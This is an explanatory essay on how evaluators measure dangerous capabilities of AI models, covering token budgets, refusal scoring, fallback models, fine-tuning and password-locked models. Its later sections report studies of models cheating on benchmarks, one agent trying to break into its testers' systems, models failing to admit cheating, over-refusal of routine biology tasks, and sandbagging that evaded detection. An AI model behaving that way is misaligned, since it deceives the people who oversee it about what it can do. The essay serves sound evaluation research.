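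Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for attempts to work, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that would fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the budget at which it is lowest. This method is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can set the limit too low for an inability argument. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed at $2 a run, and 28 succeed at $10 a run. The cost per success rises from $10 to about $36, so the method favours the smaller budget. Yet the eight additional successes may be the most dangerous ones, and someone who needs only one of them would gladly pay the higher cost.

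The price of computing is also falling. If it halved every year, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $300 in five years. For a model whose weights are public, evaluators should allow for that fall now, because the developer can't withdraw the model later. A budget that is large enough for today's models also may not be enough for their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest budget models can use effectively has grown over time.

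Nobody can afford to test every model with a state's budget, so evaluators will have to extrapolate from smaller budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles. If that trend continued, the model would score about 48% with 500 million. The trend has to end by 100%, and it may end much earlier if the model can't do the remaining tasks.

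Shorter runs can at least show which model is stronger. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations using 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the full evaluation. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could do. An inability argument depends on that prediction, so evaluators still need some long runs on the most dangerous tasks.

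## Sorting failures and scoring refusals

After the final runs, evaluators have to read the records to find out why each run passed or failed, because some failures don't come from a lack of skill and some passes aren't genuine. They also need a rule for scoring the tasks that the model refused, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly.

### Three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly every kind of task. One example is an agent that waits for human approval when nobody is there. A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or forget its goal halfway through a long task.

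The remaining category is the trade-off, where a fix for one task may harm performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a task. Telling it to check less would help with that task but cause mistakes in work that needs care.

METR counts an ethical refusal as a spurious failure because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove it, and anyone who obtained the weights could do that. This reasoning applies only to capability tests, because refusals are part of what a safeguard test measures.

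Other bad habits are harder to classify. METR considers a habit spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and the model consistently errs in the same direction. A model that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a bias that training can correct. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, it probably has poor judgment, which is a real failure.

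Evaluators work on all three kinds of failure in the development tasks, but on the test tasks they leave real failures alone. When they find a spurious failure there, they can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat trade-offs as spurious, or look for a reasonable fix on the development tasks and accept whatever failures remain on the test tasks.

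Counting a refusal as a success is the cautious choice in a test of dangerous skills. If the model still scores below the danger threshold, the evaluator doesn't need to know what it would have done if it hadn't refused. If it scores above the threshold, the evaluator needs to test a version that refuses less, because rerunning the same model will often produce another refusal.

METR had not tested experimentally whether its three categories were natural, and a developer who wants a low score has a reason to call failures "real". The guidelines therefore ask evaluators to explain every failed test run in writing, so that an outsider can check the explanations against the transcripts. If the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

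### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of a run, including the model's messages, the commands it gave and the output it got back. Four different causes can produce the same zero in the results:

| Cause | What the evaluator will find | What to do in a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The model declines or stops work for safety or policy reasons | Use a version that refuses less, or treat the result as missing |
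| Block by the provider | An error code or stock message where the answer should be | Ask the provider to turn the filter off, or treat the result as missing |
| Technical error | A crash, a missing tool or an empty output | Fix the fault and rerun |
| Inability | A genuine attempt that ends in a wrong answer or no answer | Count it as a failure |

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had to make these distinctions in thousands of transcripts. They gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. They tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold three times on every task, 5,136 runs in total.

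A program first searched each transcript for the provider's own signals. Anthropic's system gives "refusal" as the reason the output stopped, while OpenAI's uses a fixed phrase about limited access. The program also set aside technical errors. For the ordinary requests, another AI model then read the remaining transcripts in full and labelled those in which the agent itself had declined. This order is sensible because a program can easily find fixed messages, while a model can word a refusal in any way.

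Most of the refusals were blocks by providers. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks. The model itself refused another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks that got past the filter. These runs don't show what it would have done with the blocked tasks.

Nearly every combination also refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards, probably because the routine tasks contained more alarming words. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the refused tasks are the dangerous ones without looking at them.

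About 10% of the runs left no usable output. Wintermute and colleagues counted these as not blocked when they calculated refusal rates, which ranged from 1% to 74%. If some of these runs were refusals that the program failed to recognise, the lower rates in particular could be substantial underestimates.

Searching for words such as "sorry" is not enough to find a model's own refusals. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, run after agents did unexpectedly badly on hacking tasks. Some agents had called a necessary step "too dangerous", and others had stopped halfway. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were obvious to a reader, because different generations of models used different words. The paper also advises checking the test environment for faults first,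 since a missing tool can easily be mistaken for a lack of skill.

An agent can generate a lot of activity while refusing a task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by nine unnamed models. In about 30% of its attempts, one model produced around 800 messages, nearly all of them variations on an apology for not complying. It usually entered the apology in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could do the tasks it had never tried.

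Several other models worked for a while and then stopped. They declared the task impossible, asked for help or gave the user instructions. AISI calls these "soft refusals", although the models were mostly giving up, not objecting on grounds of safety. METR's list of spurious failures includes giving up with plenty of tokens left, so an evaluator should still try to fix this before blaming the model's ability. (A model might also give up on purpose to look weaker, which is hard to tell from a transcript.)

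Evaluators should read the end of a transcript as well as the beginning. On most of the biology benchmarks in LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. Someone who read only the opening would have counted such a run as a genuine attempt.

### Refusals as missing data

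Suppose a model gets 100 tasks, refuses 30 and solves 42 of the other 70. If refusals count as failures, it scores 42%. If the evaluator drops the refused tasks, the model scores 42 out of 70, or 60%. Without refusing, it would have scored between 42% and 72%, by the range given earlier, from *S* to *S* + *r*.

Counting refusals as failures assumes that the model would have solved none of the refused tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved all of them. Dropping the refused tasks from the score also assumes that the model would have solved 60% of them, the same share it solved of the tasks it attempted.

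That assumption is often wrong, because models don't refuse tasks at random. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are hard and all the refusals fall on those:

| Tasks | Number | Refused | Solved | Success on attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50 | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| Harder | 50 | 30 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 42 | 60% |

If the model had attempted the hard tasks it refused and solved 10% of them, it would have gained three more successes and scored 45%. Dropping the refusals gives 60% because most of the remaining tasks are easy. If a model instead refuses the tasks it is best at, dropping the refusals makes it look weaker than it is.

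Estimating the success rate separately for each difficulty level, as in this example, works only if the model attempted some tasks at every level. In a test of dangerous skills, it may have refused all of the most dangerous tasks. The 60% would then apply only to the milder tasks, and no calculation could recover the success rate on the refused ones. A low score on the milder tasks wouldn't support an inability argument either, because that argument depends on whether the model can do the tasks it refused.

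Dropping refusals also makes it harder to compare models, since each model is scored on its own set of tasks. An evaluator can compare two models on only the tasks both attempted, but there may be few of those, and they will tend to be the harmless ones.

All of this assumes that the evaluator has found every refusal. If 10 of the 28 apparent failures in the example were refusals, the upper limit would rise from 72% to 82%.

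Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, dropped refusals when they scored eight models on three biology tasks. They counted a run as refused if the provider returned a refusal, or if the agent gave no answer or only part of one and cited safety concerns. One of the tasks was to design DNA fragments that a company could make and a laboratory could join together. Five of the models did as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

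| Model | Refused | Score with refusals dropped | Possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 91% | 66–94% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 71% | 34–86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 70% | 35–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 42–100% |

Opus 4.6 has the only perfect score, but it earned it on 42% of the samples. Its range is so wide that it could be the best or nearly the worst of the five. The ranges do settle one question, however. Sonnet 4.6 would have scored below the older Sonnet 4 even if it had done every refused sample perfectly, so refusals alone can't explain why the newer model did worse. (The two models had different settings for how long they could reason, and luck also plays a part.)

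On a task about getting a DNA order past the safety checks that synthesis companies use, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, and Opus 4 refused 90%. Liu and colleagues sensibly left all four scores blank. But they write that every model they tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, which they can't support for the half of the models that have no score on this one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused nothing, scored 78%, while the experts averaged 22%.

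### One model released as two products

Evaluators usually can't find out how a model would have done on the tasks it refused. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a partial exception, because the two models have the same weights. According to their shared system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

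When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the response depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Programmers who connect directly get a block and a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model take over. Evaluators therefore have to watch for answers from a different model. In the coding tool Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anyone who read only the answers would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

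On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard triggered and Opus took over. If those trials had counted as failures, Fable would have scored between 63.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many of them Opus solved.

The comparison with Mythos also gives a rough idea of what the fallback hid. If the two products did equally well on the trials that Fable finished alone, the whole 3.7-point difference came from the other 20.9%, where Mythos must have scored about 18 points higher than Fable did with Opus's help. Over the whole benchmark, Mythos beat Opus by only about 5 points. Only about 90 trials fell back, so chance could explain much of the difference between these two leads, but it suggests that the safeguards activated on tasks where the new model had an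 unusually large lead.

Outside benchmarkers had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score Fable's refusals. Artificial Analysis (2026) let Opus answer the tasks Fable refused and included those answers in Fable's total. Fable came first on the company's index with a score of 64.9, with about 8% of the tasks going to Opus.

Vals AI, another benchmarking company, met many refusals when it tested Fable on biology and cybersecurity questions, and it scored the model both ways. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives results with Opus as the fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, Fable's overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

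Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond was 94.1%, so counting refusals as failures made the model look almost 40 points less able than it was. The score with fallback was nearly right, but only because Opus 4.8 is also very good at this test. Where Opus is much weaker, its answers pull the score down. On cybersecurity, for example, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus answers the requests, whereas Mythos is far better than Opus at developing exploits.

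Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable finished alone from those that Opus took over. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it finished alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. The pass rate on the tasks that Opus took over was 17.6%. With both groups included, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. If Fable refused about 35% of tasks, as the article states, its combined rate would be 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the organisers may have counted refusals in more than one way.

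The article argues that testing the model without its safeguards would not settle how good Fable is, because the public can't use that version. That is right for a customer choosing a product, and a score that includes refusals or fallbacks is more useful to them. But an argument that the model is unable to do something still has to be about the model without its safeguards, even if no customer will ever use it.

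A change in safeguards can also change the public version's scores, even if the model itself is no better or worse. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later rereleased it with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, the classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, and the model scored 54.8% on a software benchmark, roughly 10 points lower than in June. A score for a protected model should therefore come with the date and, if possible, the version of the safeguards.

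Refusals were still frequent on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity when Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback models, and 79.03% if the 23 of the 267 runs that needed them count as failures. Those percentages correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so the fallback models must have succeeded on 16 of the 23 runs. Dropping all 23 would give 86.5%, and counting them all as successes would give 87.6%. The choice of rule still matters, but it changes the score by less than nine points.

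Readers can calculate the score under whichever rule suits their question only if evaluators publish the counts. It would be enough to list how many runs the model completed alone, how many another model completed, how many failed after a genuine attempt, and how many ended in a refusal, a block or a technical error.

### Successes that don't count

A run can also succeed for the wrong reason, such as the model having seen the answer during training. METR doesn't accept a surprisingly high score as proof of memorisation, since the model may be good at the task. It looks for long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or for a finished program written in one go when the task would normally take several rounds of debugging. If the evidence is strong and memorisation has raised the score significantly, evaluators should exclude the task and reweight the others.

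New tasks avoid much of the problem. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the company had collected almost all of the model's training data.

An agent with internet access can look up an answer it hasn't memorised. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", in which the agent exploits a weakness in the scoring. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, GPT-5 solved three challenges with answers it had found online, and o3 solved one. On an internal benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some crashed the server instead and still received credit. NIST found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of its runs on the internal benchmark.

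Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. All the models AISI checked in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter.

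In one case, AISI mistakenly set up an impossible task. The agent tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt might have worked against less secure systems.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some runs where it did, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

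AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed cases. AISI staff also read transcripts before publishing a capability result. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, though this is hard to verify. AISI also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

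In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling agents not to cheat stops them. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges, each with no warning, a standard warning and a severe one, then audited all 1,518 transcripts. They conclude that agents cheat routinely on such benchmarks and that this inflates pass rates far beyond the models' real ability. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in only 0.3 to 3.4% of transcripts. Audits can differ this much partly because some count attempts and others count only successes.

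An evaluator who finds a dishonest success still doesn't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Such runs are missing data too, but they lower the bottom of the range, whereas refusals raise the top. If *S* is the share of runs scored as successes, *c* the share that succeeded by cheating and *r* the share refused, then

*S* − *c* ≤ honest score without refusals ≤ *S* + *r*

If 5 of the 42 successes in the earlier example came from cheating, the range would widen from 42–72% to 37–72%.

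Many evaluators mark these runs as failures, as Anthropic did when Mythos 5 appeared to have looked up answers to Humanity's Last Exam. That is reasonable for a ranking, because the developer benefits from a high score and, as NIST points out, loopholes put models that follow the rules at a disadvantage. In a test of dangerous skills, however, marking the run as a failure could hide a real ability, so it is better to close the loophole and run the task again.

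Developers could abuse reruns as well, by declaring successes spurious until the score is low enough. METR therefore allows evaluators to change and repeat a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than the original human testers did. Evaluators should also record how the agent cheated, because breaking into the scoring system shows that it can break into a computer system, even though this doesn't count as solving the task.

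## Fine-tuning the model on the task

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike adjusting its prompts, tools or token budget. Evaluators can use it to train a model on the kind of task they are testing. They need to do this before arguing that an openly released model lacks an ability, because attackers can retrain the model too. Fine-tuning is also useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because it can remove habits that hide ability, such as giving up early, avoiding harmful subjects or underperforming on purpose.

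How much training is appropriate depends on the adversary. Someone with the weights can teach the model new skills, and a skill is equally dangerous whether the model learned it this way or already had it. A customer who can only send requests to a hosted model can't do this, so if the evaluator teaches the model something new, its score will overstate what the customer could get out of it. In that case, the evaluator has to distinguish abilities the model already had from those the training added.

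### Learning from demonstrations and from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects good solutions to some of the tasks and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning requires no example solutions, but it requires reliable scoring and a model that sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If it succeeds on average once in a million, the chance is 0.1%, and training will probably have no successes to reinforce.

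Good demonstrations are expensive because experts usually have to write them. In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer points out that people can partly make up for a model's advantages by working longer, such as by spending a week on a task an agent does in five minutes. But a person's method may not suit the model. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to work like the experts might do worse than before.

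With reinforcement learning, the model can find its own methods, though it may miss the best ones or deliberately avoid them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that developers can make a stronger case for safety if a dangerous skill doesn't appear even after reinforcement learning, but that a model might recognise the test and hide what it can do.

Evaluators also have to choose which tasks to train on and which to keep for the test. If the two sets are very similar, training may teach the model the test. If they differ too much, a habit that lowers the test score may never show up in training, so training won't remove it. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks split into two sets of five, where only the test set includes a task about collusion between AI systems. A model that held back only on that task would still hold back on it after training.

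### Password-locked models

When fine-tuning raises a score, an evaluator usually can't tell how much ability remains hidden, because the model's full ability is unknown. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with the scores the locked models would get with it.

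Most of the experiments used models with about seven billion parameters. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

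The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, in which the company trained Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code-explanation task, training on correct reference answers still left a large gap between the locked model's performance and its real ability. Training on answers written by the strong version of the model closed that gap, so even correct demonstrations can work poorly if the model can't imitate them well.

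Training on one kind of problem usually restored the model's performance on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from one category or difficulty level restored full performance on the rest. This recovery also carried over between code and mathematics, even when each subject had its own password. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether each answer was right. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes, but worked less well in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model produced random text. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped the model reach a high score sooner.

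These results probably make fine-tuning look more effective than it would be on a naturally hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the models shortly before locking it, which may have made it easy to bring back. To check, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the number of demonstrations was still small. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later used password-locked models to compare other elicitation techniques.

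### Telling revealed ability from taught ability

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional would be reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary would not. Training examples can either remind a model what to do or supply the capability, as the dictionary does.

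An evaluator can't tell from the training method whether fine-tuning brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised training can teach new behaviour if the demonstrations are good enough, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what a model could already do. The model's score before training doesn't help either, because it can be zero whether the skill is hidden or missing.

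The amount a model has to learn is more informative. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it in bits. The loss on an example is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it is high when the answer is a surprise. They add up how much worse the model predicted each training example, before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new ones:

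information absorbed = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose a model starts by guessing among four options, for a loss of 2 bits, and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits. If a single example causes the whole drop, the model has absorbed 1.8 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, it averages 1.1 bits, which is 0.9 above the final loss, so the model has absorbed 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn 500 times as much. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes takes just one example.

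Yet a model can also learn a simple new behavior from very little information. Clymer thinks even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could learn to behave differently whenever the date 2024 appears in a prompt. Formatting causes a similar problem. A model that learns to write "The answer is" will quickly improve its measured performance without getting better at the task, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer.

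The measure can also miss a narrow skill. If a dangerous technique helps with only one test question in 100, learning it barely changes the average loss, even if the technique is very useful to an attacker. Needing many examples also doesn't prove that a skill is new. The locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU, even though Greenblatt and colleagues knew the ability was there. Counting bits is fairer than counting examples here, because one answer to a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits.

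A related method restricts training to a small number of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can't store much new knowledge, though they could probably store a simple rule like the one about 2024.

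Evaluators can also check whether the gain carries over to tasks they didn't train on. If training on algebra also improves a model's geometry, the algebra examples probably didn't teach it the geometry. But training can also teach a skill, such as using a search engine, that improves results in many subjects without the model knowing any more about them. A gain that doesn't carry over is also ambiguous, because a model may hold back on only one kind of task.

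Gains that the examples could not have taught are better evidence that the model already had the skill. In two of the four main tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on the weak model's own answers slightly raised the locked model's score. The effect was small, and they called it surprising, but the weak model's poor answers are unlikely to have taught the locked model to give better ones. An evaluator could also train a less capable model on the same examples. If that model improves as much as the locked one, the examples are probably teaching the skill.

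None of these signs gives a clear dividing line, so it helps to report scores after several amounts of training, just as it helps to report them at several token budgets. A large jump after ten demonstrations suggests that prompting missed an ability that an attacker could find with little effort. A gain that takes 100,000 examples matters mainly if the adversary has the weights and the money to use them.

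### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how dangerous someone could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They simulated this adversary by training the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

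The researchers trained one version for biology, another for cybersecurity, and a third that almost never refused. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and unlikely to get much closer with a little more training.

OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with its own o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. If the trained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High as well. If it did no better than the open models, releasing it would add little to what attackers already had.

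| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level hacking challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest | Equal or worse on every test |
| Hardest tasks | Below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No success in simulated networks without hints |

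Most of the biology gains came from ending refusals and from web browsing. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the trained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

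The cybersecurity version had less room to improve, because the original model never refused those tasks. Browsing didn't help much either. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which OpenAI had already done a lot of training to address. Supervised training on successful solutions from another OpenAI model didn't help.

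Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They thought that many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

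The study is good evidence about what an attacker could have done at the time, since few groups could match OpenAI's training methods. It is weaker evidence about later attackers with better methods. Wallace and colleagues also used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and they acknowledge that further training on text about dangerous biology might add knowledge that reinforcement learning doesn't.

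"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that had not been fine-tuned or given the same tools, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what open models could already do. But even a small addition isn't always safe. OpenAI, which published the paper, warns that a series of open releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

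### How common it is, and why developers leave it out

In an early 2025 comment on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, someone who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 complained that task-specific fine-tuning was "still not the norm". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its most capable public model, suggests that this hasn't changed much for models OpenAI hosts. It lists scaffolding and prompting as the elicitation methods, and says that additional fine-tuning could bring out more capability than the tests did. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the model for some biology tests, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI gave outside testers a helpful-only version of an earlier model, but such versions aren't trained for particular tasks.

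More elicitation would not have changed the outcome for several of Astra's risks, because OpenAI already treats the model as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. But OpenAI also argues that Astra falls short of Critical in biology and High in self-improvement, and fine-tuning could change those conclusions. On one biology test, predicting how well viruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, against a provisional warning level of 0.75. It is unknown whether training would close that gap.

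Cost is a reasonable objection to repeating the gpt-oss study for every model and every risk, but a much weaker one to a small trial. Greenblatt and colleagues recommend starting with even a few demonstrations, since these can prevent a large underestimate of what the model can do. A developer may also already have a specialised version of the model for its own use, which it can test without further training.

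Supervised training can also disrupt the way a reasoning model has learned to work through problems. If the demonstrations come from a person or another model, it may copy their style and lose some of its skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with poorly matched demonstrations support this concern. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss rewrite another model's solutions in its own words, but training on them still didn't improve its scores. Their reinforcement learning largely preserved the model's reasoning, so evaluators should choose the training method carefully rather than skip fine-tuning. As with modified releases, they can also report the higher of the scores from before and after fine-tuning.

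Developers might also expect little benefit from fine-tuning, since current models have already had so much training. The cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study supports this, but the model there was trying to do the tasks. Clymer thought prompting a helpful-only model was enough for the models of his time, because he doubted that they could underperform selectively. OpenAI found in tests that Astra could underperform selectively when instructed to, and concluded that the company would probably be unable to catch this reliably if the model tried to hide it.

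## Checking whether the model is underperforming on purpose

A sandbagging model accepts a task and deliberately does it badly, and its transcript can look just like that of a model that tried and failed. This makes sandbagging harder to account for than open refusals, which evaluators can count and allow for. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it would be hard to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability by monitoring only a model's actions.

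The range given earlier for a model's score without refusals, from *S* to *S* + *r*, assumes that the model was trying whenever it didn't refuse. If it also fails on purpose in a share *u* of its runs, then

score with full effort ≤ *S* + *r* + *u*

Evaluators can count refusals, but they can't tell from the transcripts how many other failures were deliberate. Suppose a model scores 18% and never refuses. If it deliberately failed half of the tasks it got wrong, and could have done them, its real score is 59%.

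A helpful-only model can still sandbag, because training against refusals corrects a model for declining a task but not for giving a wrong answer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that such training could even cause hidden underperformance, if the model starts doing tasks badly instead of declining them.

In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer writes that helpful-only training is likely to remove a general aversion to harmful subjects, because the aversion will probably show up during training if some of the tasks are dangerous. A model that underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most for its release might never do so during training, so the training wouldn't correct it.

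A score well below chance is suspicious. Someone guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, and would get 10 or fewer right out of 100 less than once in 1,000 tries. A model that does this badly probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, unless the scoring is faulty. A model that scores 25% or higher could still be underperforming on purpose.

### Trying to spot sandbagging

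An evaluator can try to show that the model isn't sandbagging, or train it in a way that would remove any sandbagging. Clymer lists three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does worse on hard tasks than on easy ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sandbagged without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. Evaluators can therefore no longer safely assume that a model can't work out how to sandbag.

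The other two kinds of evidence depend on knowing what to expect. If a model underperforms on a few tasks, those scores should stand out because its other scores are higher. If it underperforms on many tasks, developers will probably train the behavior away, because they work hard to make models better at most things. But many abilities don't improve smoothly from one model to the next, and for some unusual skills nobody knows how well a model ought to do.

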